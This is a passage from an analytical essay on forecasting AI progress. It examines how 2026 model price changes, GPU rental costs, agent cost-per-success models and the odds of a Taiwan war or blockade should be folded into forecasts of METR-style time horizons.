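The cost ranking on a given day can also change if engineers make one model cheaper to run and leave another unchanged. OpenAI did something like this in July 2026, three weeks after introducing GPT-5.6, which comes in cheap (Luna), mid-range (Terra) and advanced (Sol) versions. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the company cut Luna's price by roughly 80% and Terra's by 20% after improving the systems that serve them. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* lists the new prices per million output tokens as $1.20 for Luna and $12 for Terra, which implies earlier prices of about $6 and $15.

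The ranking within the family stayed the same because Luna, already the cheaper model, got the larger cut. Luna's price fell 80% and Terra's fell 20%, which took Terra from 2.5 times Luna's price to ten times. If the cuts had been swapped, Terra would have cost $3 and Luna $4.80, reversing their order.

Two weeks later DeepSeek raised its prices. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports that a million output tokens from V4 Flash, the cheaper of two models, rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours, with off-peak hours at half price. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* gives the increase for V4 Pro. The table combines these output prices per million tokens.

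| Model | July 2026, before the changes | Late August 2026, at peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $3.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6.00 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $15.00 | $12.00 |

The prices of DeepSeek's own models changed almost exactly as the premise predicts. Both rose about 4.6-fold, so Pro still costs three times as much as Flash. But the order between the two companies' models changed. Luna used to cost nearly seven times as much as V4 Pro, and now it costs less than a third as much at peak hours and is also cheaper off-peak. Flash costs more than Luna only during DeepSeek's peak hours, 9 am to noon and 2 to 6 pm in Beijing, so the order of those two changes several times a day.

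The gap between Luna and Flash at peak hours is only 10%, so a small difference in how many tokens each uses on a task would cancel it. The reversal with V4 Pro is harder to explain away, but the order of prices may have reversed without the order of costs changing. DeepSeek's old price began as a promotion that was due to end in May. The Financial Times, cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, reported that American laboratories were lowering prices to keep customers who were switching to Chinese rivals. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* instead attributes its cuts to improvements in the models, the systems that run them and the software that connects them to tools. Improvements to shared systems would normally help all the models, so the uneven cuts suggest either that much of the work was specific to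 Luna or that OpenAI wanted to compete on low-priced models. Forecasters shouldn't treat these price changes as measurements of compute.

DeepSeek's price rise also affected some tasks much more than others. At peak hours the price of new input to V4 Pro tripled, the price of output rose 4.5-fold, and the price of cached input (text the system has already processed and stored) rose twelvefold. The cost of a task in which the model reads 200,000 tokens of new text and writes 10,000 rose about threefold, from 0.66 yuan to 2.07. For an agent that rereads its own history, with 20 million cached tokens in all, and writes 100,000, the cost would have risen about eightfold, from 1.1 yuan to 8.7. A ranking of models by cost for one of these tasks therefore need not hold for the other.

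Newer chips could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average chip now does about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of raw compute as it did a year ago. If a shortage delayed those chips, models that do long agent tasks would probably lose more than models that answer short questions.

### Redesign and mixing models

A laboratory short of chips may change a model's design, which changes $q$. OpenAI changed the design of GPT-5, although its supply of chips was growing. The nearest case in 2026 is Z.AI, which released the smaller GLM-5.4 in the month it had planned to release GLM-5.5. If GLM-5.5 comes out later, it will probably still be the more expensive model, so the ranking won't have changed. But Z.AI's series now has an extra cheap model, so the crossing model may come one place later. Safeguards against distillation may also have contributed to Z.AI's change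 of plan, so this is weak evidence of redesign under scarcity.

Developers also have reasons to change designs even when their compute supply is uninterrupted. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord predicts that the growth of inference compute will limit how widely laboratories can serve their models and how many people can afford them, so laboratories will put some effort back into pre-training. A larger model that writes shorter chains of thought might cost more or less per task than the model it replaces. Developers also do not always charge more for newer models. According to Global Times, Anthropic launched Opus 5 at $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5.

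Customers can also change how they divide work between models. OpenAI suggests using Sol to plan a piece of software and Luna to write and test it. Engadget gives Sol's price as $30 per million output tokens. If Sol wrote a tenth of the tokens and Luna the rest, the average price would be about $4 per million, less than a seventh of Sol's price. After a price rise, customers would still cut back on the most expensive model first, but those who could no longer afford to use Sol alone might keep it for a smaller share of the work.

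### Rivals with different chips and contracts

Rival laboratories don't all run their models on the same chips, and in 2026 rents rose much faster for some chips than for others. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. If one laboratory's model cost $10 per task on H100s and a rival's cost $6 on H200s, those rises would bring the costs to $13.50 and $15.60, reversing their order with no change to either model.

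Such a reversal is possible only if the two costs are close. The rent of an H200 rose 1.9 times as much as the rent of an H100, so models whose costs differ by more than a factor of 1.9 would keep their order. In the worked series, each model needs four times the compute of the last, so this difference in rents could not change the order. Newer chips also don't always gain on older ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the premium for the B300 over the B200, another Blackwell chip, fell from about 27% to 14% over one week in late November.

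Large technology companies can also secure supplies through long-term contracts, while startups and small cloud providers may have to pay more, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The Indian cloud company CloudPe bought much of its fleet before prices rose and expects cloud prices in India to go up by only 15–20% over 12 to 18 months. Nvidia's US list price for one workstation chip had already risen by about a fifth since earlier in the year, from $13,250 to $16,000. A laboratory with old contracts could therefore undercut a rival that had to rent at current prices, even if its model used more compute.

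Differences between chips matter less within one laboratory. If a laboratory can run any of its models on any of its chips, the real cost of a chip-hour is the same whichever model uses it, because the laboratory gives up the chance to use that hour for another model or rent it out. The ranking of its own models by cost therefore doesn't change.

Sellers can pass on higher hardware costs unevenly. *Alibaba, Tencent hike cloud prices as AI boom drives up hardware costs* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that in March Alibaba announced increases of 5–34% for several AI computing products, Baidu announced increases of 5–30%, and Tencent raised the price of its Hunyuan 2.0 models by more than 400%. Hardware costs can hardly explain a difference that large. These Chinese cloud companies had long competed by cutting prices, so Tencent may have been ending a subsidy as well as passing on a cost.

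A laboratory may also keep its prices the same and let its service get worse. According to The Decoder, David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, told The Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept failing. The failures raised the cost of using Opus 4.6 for Retool, but a ranking by list price would not have shown the increase.

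### Does cost per success grow exponentially?

An argument in *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) implies that the price of compute hardly affects which tasks are worth giving to an AI agent. If so, a shortage can't do much to change the order in which models become too costly. The argument starts from Ord's idea that an agent's chance of success has a half-life. The agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, so if it completes a one-hour task half the time, it completes a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

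Let $h$ be the half-life, $a$ the cost of the agent per hour of human work and $w$ the human wage. A task of length $t$ takes $2^{t/h}$ attempts on average, so each success costs $a\,t\,2^{t/h}$, while a person costs $w\,t$. The agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than

$$t^* = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{w}{a}\right)$$

In Stakenborg's base case, an agent takes 80 steps per hour of human work at $0.22 each, so $a$ is $17.60. The half-life is five hours and the wage is $150 an hour. The limit is then about 15 hours, or 14 with Stakenborg's allowance for the extra text an agent must reread as a task goes on. Past the limit, the agent's costs rise very quickly. For a 24-hour task, an agent costs 4.3 times as much as a person. An 80-hour task takes an agent 65,536 attempts and costs $124 million, while a person would do it for $12,000.

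Halving the price of compute raises the limit by one half-life, from about 15 hours to 20, and a tenfold cut raises it only to about 32. Doubling the half-life has about the same effect as the tenfold cut, because the limit is proportional to the half-life. (Stakenborg puts the limit at 40 to 60 hours for a half-life of ten hours, but the equations give about 30.) On this argument, a shortage does more harm by delaying better models than by making existing ones more expensive. Doubling the price of compute would lower the limit from 15 hours to 10, while a delay that left customers with half the half-life they had expected would leave the limit under eight hours.

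Even under these equations, cheaper compute makes a substantial difference unless the agent already costs much less than a person. If the agent costs half as much per hour as a person, the limit is one half-life, and halving the agent's price doubles the limit. A shortage most threatens models that cost close to the human wage, and price matters a great deal for them.

The bigger doubt is whether success falls off exponentially with task length. If the half-life were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, which fits a more gradual decline. On METR's curve, with $\beta = 1$, an agent with a five-hour horizon completes an 80-hour task about once in 17 attempts, compared with once in 65,536 under a constant half-life. The base-case limit then becomes 38 hours, and halving the price of compute raises it to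 80. So the claim that cheaper compute barely moves the limit depends on the shape of the curve at lengths where agents rarely succeed and measurements are few.

Opus 4.7's success with a software package that would take an engineer two to 17 weeks fits the exponential badly. Even with a half-life of 27 hours, the model would have about a one in eight chance of completing a two-week task, and a one in tens of millions chance of completing a 17-week task. A single success is weak evidence about the average, but it makes the longest estimates hard to believe if the exponential holds.

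The $124 million cost also applies only if a firm keeps paying for attempts. METR cites a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues that assigns each problem to whichever is cheaper, a model or a human expert. A firm that tries an agent once and then hires a person loses at most the price of the attempt and the check. Leaving checks aside, one attempt is worth making if $a$ is less than the chance of success times $w$, the same condition as in Stakenborg's equations. The 80-hour task is beyond that limit, but a firm that tried the agent on it once would lose about $1,900, not $124 million.

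Checking adds further to the agent's cost. Stakenborg counts the cost of review roughly once per finished task, but someone also has to check the failed attempts unless a computer can do it.

Stakenborg considers splitting long tasks into short ones and estimates that this would cut the cost of the 24-hour task to one or two times the human cost. The base case suggests a larger saving. Stakenborg's figure for a two-hour task is about $94, so twelve of them cost about $1,125, and eleven handoffs at $15 each bring the total to about $1,290, or 36% of what a person would charge. But tasks that split so cleanly are hard to find, and Stakenborg names architectural decisions, strategic planning and original research as work that doesn't.

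The five-hour half-life is also out of date. Stakenborg thought multi-week work would be viable only with a half-life above 40 hours, which would need either very expensive scaling or a breakthrough that let agents learn during a task. METR's figure is already 27 hours. At the same hourly cost, a 27-hour half-life would put the limit at about 83 hours, or two working weeks, even with the exponential.

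Another objection, from a participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, is that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, while the comparison with wages assumes it is worth exactly twice as much. If the value of a finished project grows faster than its length, firms could afford agents on longer tasks than any of these limits suggest. Nobody in the discussion had measured how value grows with length.

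### When the premise holds

A delay or a price rise doesn't change which of two models from the same laboratory costs more if the laboratory keeps both designs, can run either on the same chips, and doesn't make one much more efficient than the other. The 2026 record fits this well, since neither OpenAI's price cuts nor DeepSeek's price rise changed the ranking within its own model family, even though OpenAI's cuts were very uneven.

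For the order of costs to hold between models from rival laboratories, the gap between their costs also has to be larger than the factor by which one cost changes relative to the other. A twofold gap would have been enough for the changes in H100 and H200 rents in 2026. List prices would have required a gap of about 23-fold, because the prices of V4 Pro and Luna moved by that factor relative to each other in a few weeks.

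For the same model to be the first that costs more than a person, the price of compute has to fall by as much between releases as it did before. If releases slow from every six months to every year, the price has to fall about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. If it falls faster than that, the first model to cost more than a person comes later in the series. A war that stopped Taiwan's factories would probably stop prices from falling, and in the worked series the third model would then be the first to cost more than a person, instead of the fourth.

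## Adding a possible shortage or war to a forecast

If a war stopped Taiwan's chip factories for 20 months, the one-month horizon would arrive around May 2029 instead of September 2027. A complete forecast accounts for both possibilities, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely the war is and combine the two dates.

### Conditional and overall forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event happens, or only if it doesn't. An overall forecast, which many forecasters call "all things considered", weights every case by its probability.

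Mixing forecasts that assume no war with forecasts that include the chance of one creates false disagreements and hides real ones. Suppose one forecaster expects a model in January 2029 if there is no war, and a colleague expects it in May 2029 all things considered. If the colleague's date includes a 20% chance of a war that would delay the model by 20 months, that chance adds four months on average, so the two agree. Averaging their dates gives March 2029, which neither of them believes. A planner who took the May date and then added an allowance for war would count the risk of war twice.

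The two kinds of forecast also need different tests. If a war breaks out, a forecast that assumed peace no longer applies, so the war doesn't prove it wrong. In April, Epoch AI predicted what would happen to chip production if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed during the Iran war. That prediction was easy to check because ships largely stayed away from the strait for months.

A forecast that extends METR's trend is also conditional, because it assumes that future shocks will be no larger than past ones. The trend was measured over a period that included the 2022 export controls, the compute shortage of 2026 and the war in Iran, so the doubling time already reflects shocks of that size. The forecast needs a separate adjustment only for a larger shock, such as the loss of Taiwan's chip factories.

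### A war that isn't about AI

In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, written around the start of 2026, Baram Sosis complains that AI forecasters rarely say whether their forecasts account for a possible war. Sosis thinks forecasters can reasonably leave wars out of a model, as long as they say so and estimate the chance of a war when that chance is significant.

Sosis also thinks forecasters misjudge why a war would start, because most of them assume that a conflict over Taiwan would be about AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider an invasion or a blockade only because the United States is ahead in compute. In another scenario that Sosis cites, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

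But Beijing has reasons to move against Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, and it might do so before it pays serious attention to advanced AI. China is building landing barges and practising amphibious landings with civilian ferries. Its armed forces reportedly aim to be ready by 2027, their centenary. Xi Jinping is in his seventies and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, and slower growth and an ageing population could make the next few years look like China's best chance. If Sosis is right, the risk of war accumulates with each year that advanced AI takes to arrive.

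The argument is weaker if advanced AI arrives soon, because a war then has little time to come first. Sosis had in mind a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. With one member's median settings, the model gave 2031 for an AI that can take over all of a laboratory's coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, objected that these dates were a misleading summary of the group's views. Sosis conceded that the forecasts left a lot of probability before 2030, and that anyone confident of such early dates should give the argument less weight. Another commenter replied that even these forecasters put the chance of an automated coder by January 2028 at 27% or less, so a war in January 2027 would probably still come first.

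Progress in 2026 has strengthened the objection. On METR's current trend, the best model's horizon reaches a year of work in October 2028, so a war would have to start in less than two years to come first. Sosis's argument matters most to people who expect the trend to slow down, or who think work that a computer can't check will take much longer.

### The odds of a conflict

When Sosis wrote, the play-money market Manifold gave a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance that it would do so before 2030. Sosis thought 22% was a bit high, and odds since then have been lower. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 15.5% in mid-June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026), and 13% on 29 July, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December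 31, 2027?* Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* was at 32% at some point after early May 2025.

Two sets of older forecasts help show how much a question's wording matters. On Metaculus, a site that combines many volunteers' predictions, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) covered several end dates, and a related question covered a blockade. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* combined invasion, blockade and attack in one question about the next six months.

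| Wording of the question | Platform and date | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| "Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?" | Polymarket, 29 July 2026 | 13% |
| "full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030" | Manifold, exact date unknown (after early May 2025) | 32% |
| "full-scale invasion of Taiwan" by 2028 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 10% |
| "full-scale blockade against Taiwan" before 2030 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 40% |
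| "full-scale blockade against Taiwan" before 2035 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 70% |
| "invade, blockade, or attack the main island of Taiwan in the next six months" | RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2025 | 1% |

None of these questions covers whether Taiwan's chip exports would stop, which is what someone forecasting AI needs to know. A user on Manifold quotes Metaculus's test for an invasion, which requires China to deploy at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. Missiles could wreck TSMC's factories without meeting that test, and an invasion could meet it but fail while the factories kept working.

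A blockade could stop chip exports without troops landing in Taiwan, and Metaculus's forecasters thought one far more likely than an invasion. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *US China conflict over Taiwan* suggested that Beijing may be preparing for a customs quarantine or an economic blockade. Sosis found that market odds were higher for a limited conflict than for an invasion, but a clash between ships or aircraft might barely interrupt deliveries. Manifold's *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?* resolves to "no" if there is a limited conflict that doesn't trigger a major war.

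Converting odds to yearly rates makes it easier to compare forecasts over different periods. Polymarket's 13% over 17 months is about 9% a year. Manifold's 32% before 2030 is between 8% and 12% a year, depending on when traders gave it, so the two rates are roughly similar. Metaculus's 40% for a blockade is about 12% a year, while the RAND figure, for a broader set of events, is only 2%. Either the two groups disagreed, or both expected most of the risk to come later.

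The risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan may change from year to year. US officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They point to delays in China's military preparations and to Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. China may consider force after the election if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again. In that case, a forecast that assumes the same risk every year would overstate the risk to a model due in 2027 and understate it for one due in 2029.

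Markets are an unreliable source for these numbers. In June, traders had staked less than $1 million on Polymarket's Taiwan question, compared with $54 million on whether the United States would confirm that aliens exist. Share prices may help even less. The analyst in Business Today said nobody has a good idea how to price a war over Taiwan, and noted that the Dow fell only about 7% during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

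Forecasters can also estimate how likely a war is under different conditions. In July 2025, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, gave an 11.5% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2027 if Japan said it would stay out of a war, and 22% if the US president or defence secretary said the US would stay out. Someone forecasting AI progress who had used a lower figure could replace it on the day of such an announcement. Washington might make such a statement only after relations with Taiwan had already worsened, so the difference between the two estimates isn't a clean measure of how much an American promise deters China.

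### Combining the cases

Let $F(t)$ be the chance that a model is out by date $t$ if there is no war. If a war has probability $w$ and adds $s$ months, the overall chance is

$$G(t) = (1-w)\,F(t) + w\,F(t-s)$$

Suppose the forecast without a war is a bell curve centred on June 2029 with a standard deviation of 12 months, and there is a 20% chance of a war that would delay the model by 24 months. The table gives dates in months before (−) or after June 2029. The 90th percentile is the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure the model will be out.

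| | Without a war | Overall | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −15.4 | −13.8 | 1.6 |
| Median | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 90th percentile | 15.4 | 25.9 | 10.5 |

A 20% chance of a war that causes a 24-month delay moves the mean 4.8 months later. The median moves less, because the other 80% of the probability stays where it was. The late end of the forecast moves most, and nearly nine in ten of the cases beyond the new 90th percentile involve a war. Adding 4.8 months to every date would put the median more than a month too late and the 90th percentile almost six months too early.

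The probability $w$ should count only wars that start early enough to delay the model. A war can't delay a finished model, and new chips would keep coming online for three to six months after the factories closed. For a model due in September 2027, only a war that began by about next spring would make much difference. If the chance of war is about 9% a year, the chance of one starting by then is 3–5%. At 4%, with the same spread and the same delay, the median moves later by less than three weeks. For a model due in five years, the same yearly rate gives a chance of about 40%, and the median moves later by almost nine months.

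This calculation treats the war and the pace of AI as independent, but they may not be. Rapid progress in American laboratories might push Beijing to act sooner, a step that China's leaders consider in *AI 2027*. In that case, some of the war risk would apply to the early dates, which the formula leaves almost unchanged.

With several kinds of shock, the forecaster needs a separate term for each and has to avoid counting the same event twice. The 32% chance of an invasion before 2030 can't simply be added to the 40% chance of a blockade, because an invasion would probably involve a blockade. If it always did, the chance of a blockade without an invasion would be only 8%. Assuming an invasion causes a 24-month delay and a yearlong blockade causes a six-month delay, the expected delay is about eight months if every invasion includes a blockade and ten if none does. The overlap makes little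 difference here because a blockade causes a much shorter delay.

A lasting slowdown needs a different second term, because it lengthens the wait proportionally instead of adding a fixed number of months. If compute growth halves, the wait for a one-month horizon goes from 9.5 months to 19. A 20% chance of that adds about two months to the mean wait for a one-month horizon and four or five months for a one-year horizon. There are no market odds on compute growth halving, so a forecaster has to guess the probability as well as the effect.

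### How published forecasts treat shocks

According to Sosis, the AI Futures Project does not mention the possibility of a conflict in its overall forecasts. Readers can't tell whether the forecasters gave a war little weight or left it out. Anyone who adjusts the dates for a war therefore risks counting it twice.

Whitfill and colleagues are clearer, because they tie their dates to OpenAI's spending plans. Their forecast includes a gradual slowdown in compute after 2028 but not a sudden loss of chips, so someone could add the possibility of war with the formula above.

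*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, includes the risk of war in its forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions that must all be met for AI to do almost all valuable work at or below human cost by 2043. They estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are met, and multiply these to get 0.4%. One condition is that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, derails progress, and they give a 70% chance that it is met.

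War contributes little to their conclusion. Without the step for war, their estimate would be about 0.6%. Also removing the steps for regulation, delays caused by AI, pandemics and depressions would raise it to about 1%. The estimate is low mostly because of the technical and economic steps, above all a 16% chance that running such an AI becomes cheap enough.

Critics object to multiplying a long list like this because the steps are connected. If a war, a depression and a ban on large training runs each have a 30% chance, the chance of avoiding all three is 34% when they are independent but 70% when they only happen together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this problem in principle by making each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. But people find it hard to imagine that seven steps have already gone well and to raise their estimate for the eighth by enough.

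Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the loss of TSMC to delay advanced AI by a handful of years, not to make it impossible. A three-year delay would push AI past their fixed deadline if it would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2030. So a forecaster who expects AI much sooner than they do can't reuse their 70%.

For near targets, disagreement about the trend affects the forecast more than a possible shortage or war does. Models reach a one-month time horizon in September 2027 if METR's current trend continues, and around June 2028 if the gain from reinforcement learning has run out. That nine-month difference is as large as the effect of a 40% chance of war on the median in the example above.

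### One late model or a slower trend

After a shock, forecasters have to decide whether to change the whole trend or only the date of the next model. The table shows how many months the best model would lag behind the old trend in three cases: a delay to one release that does not affect the next, a four-month pause in compute growth, and a lasting halving of compute growth.

| Time since the shock | One late release | Four-month pause | Compute growth halves |
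|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 months | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A single model released after the shock reveals almost nothing. With perfect measurements, a second model would show whether the gap persists, and a third would show whether it is growing.

Real measurements are noisier. Suppose models typically fall above or below the trend by a factor of 1.5, or 0.6 doublings. At the current pace, that is about two months of progress, as large as the first gap in the table's last column. If the models come out $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ months after the shock, the standard error of the estimated change in the growth rate is

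$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{t_1^2 + t_2^2 + \cdots}}$$

doublings a month. Halving compute growth would slow progress by 0.14 doublings a month. With a new leading model every two months, it would take four models, or eight months, for that change to reach twice its standard error. To show that the gap is still growing, and isn't just left over from a pause, would take about seven models, or 14 months. If the doubling time rose only from 3.6 months to 4.8, the same tests would take six models and ten.

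These counts assume that METR measures every model on the same tasks. If it changes the tasks between models, a change in the measurements can look like a change in the trend. The step from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 27 hours in November has this problem.

Other evidence would arrive sooner. A halt in chip production would show up in sales figures within a quarter and in data centres three to six months later. A supply shock would also delay several laboratories at about the same time, whereas a failed training run delays only one. The number of releases is a poor guide, as Z.AI's smaller November model showed.

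Forecasters can use Chinese developers' releases to test whether the November export rule causes a single delay or slows the growth of the developers' compute. In the first case, Moonshot's K4 will come out late and K4's successor will be about as far behind the American models as K3 was. In the second, each flagship will be further behind than the last. Seven flagships from one developer would take at least three years, so forecasters will have to combine releases from several developers.

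They could also compare developers. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad than Z.AI and DeepSeek do. If the rule is the main cause of the delays, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than the other two. Better safeguards against distillation would slow all the developers that had relied on it, whichever chips they use.
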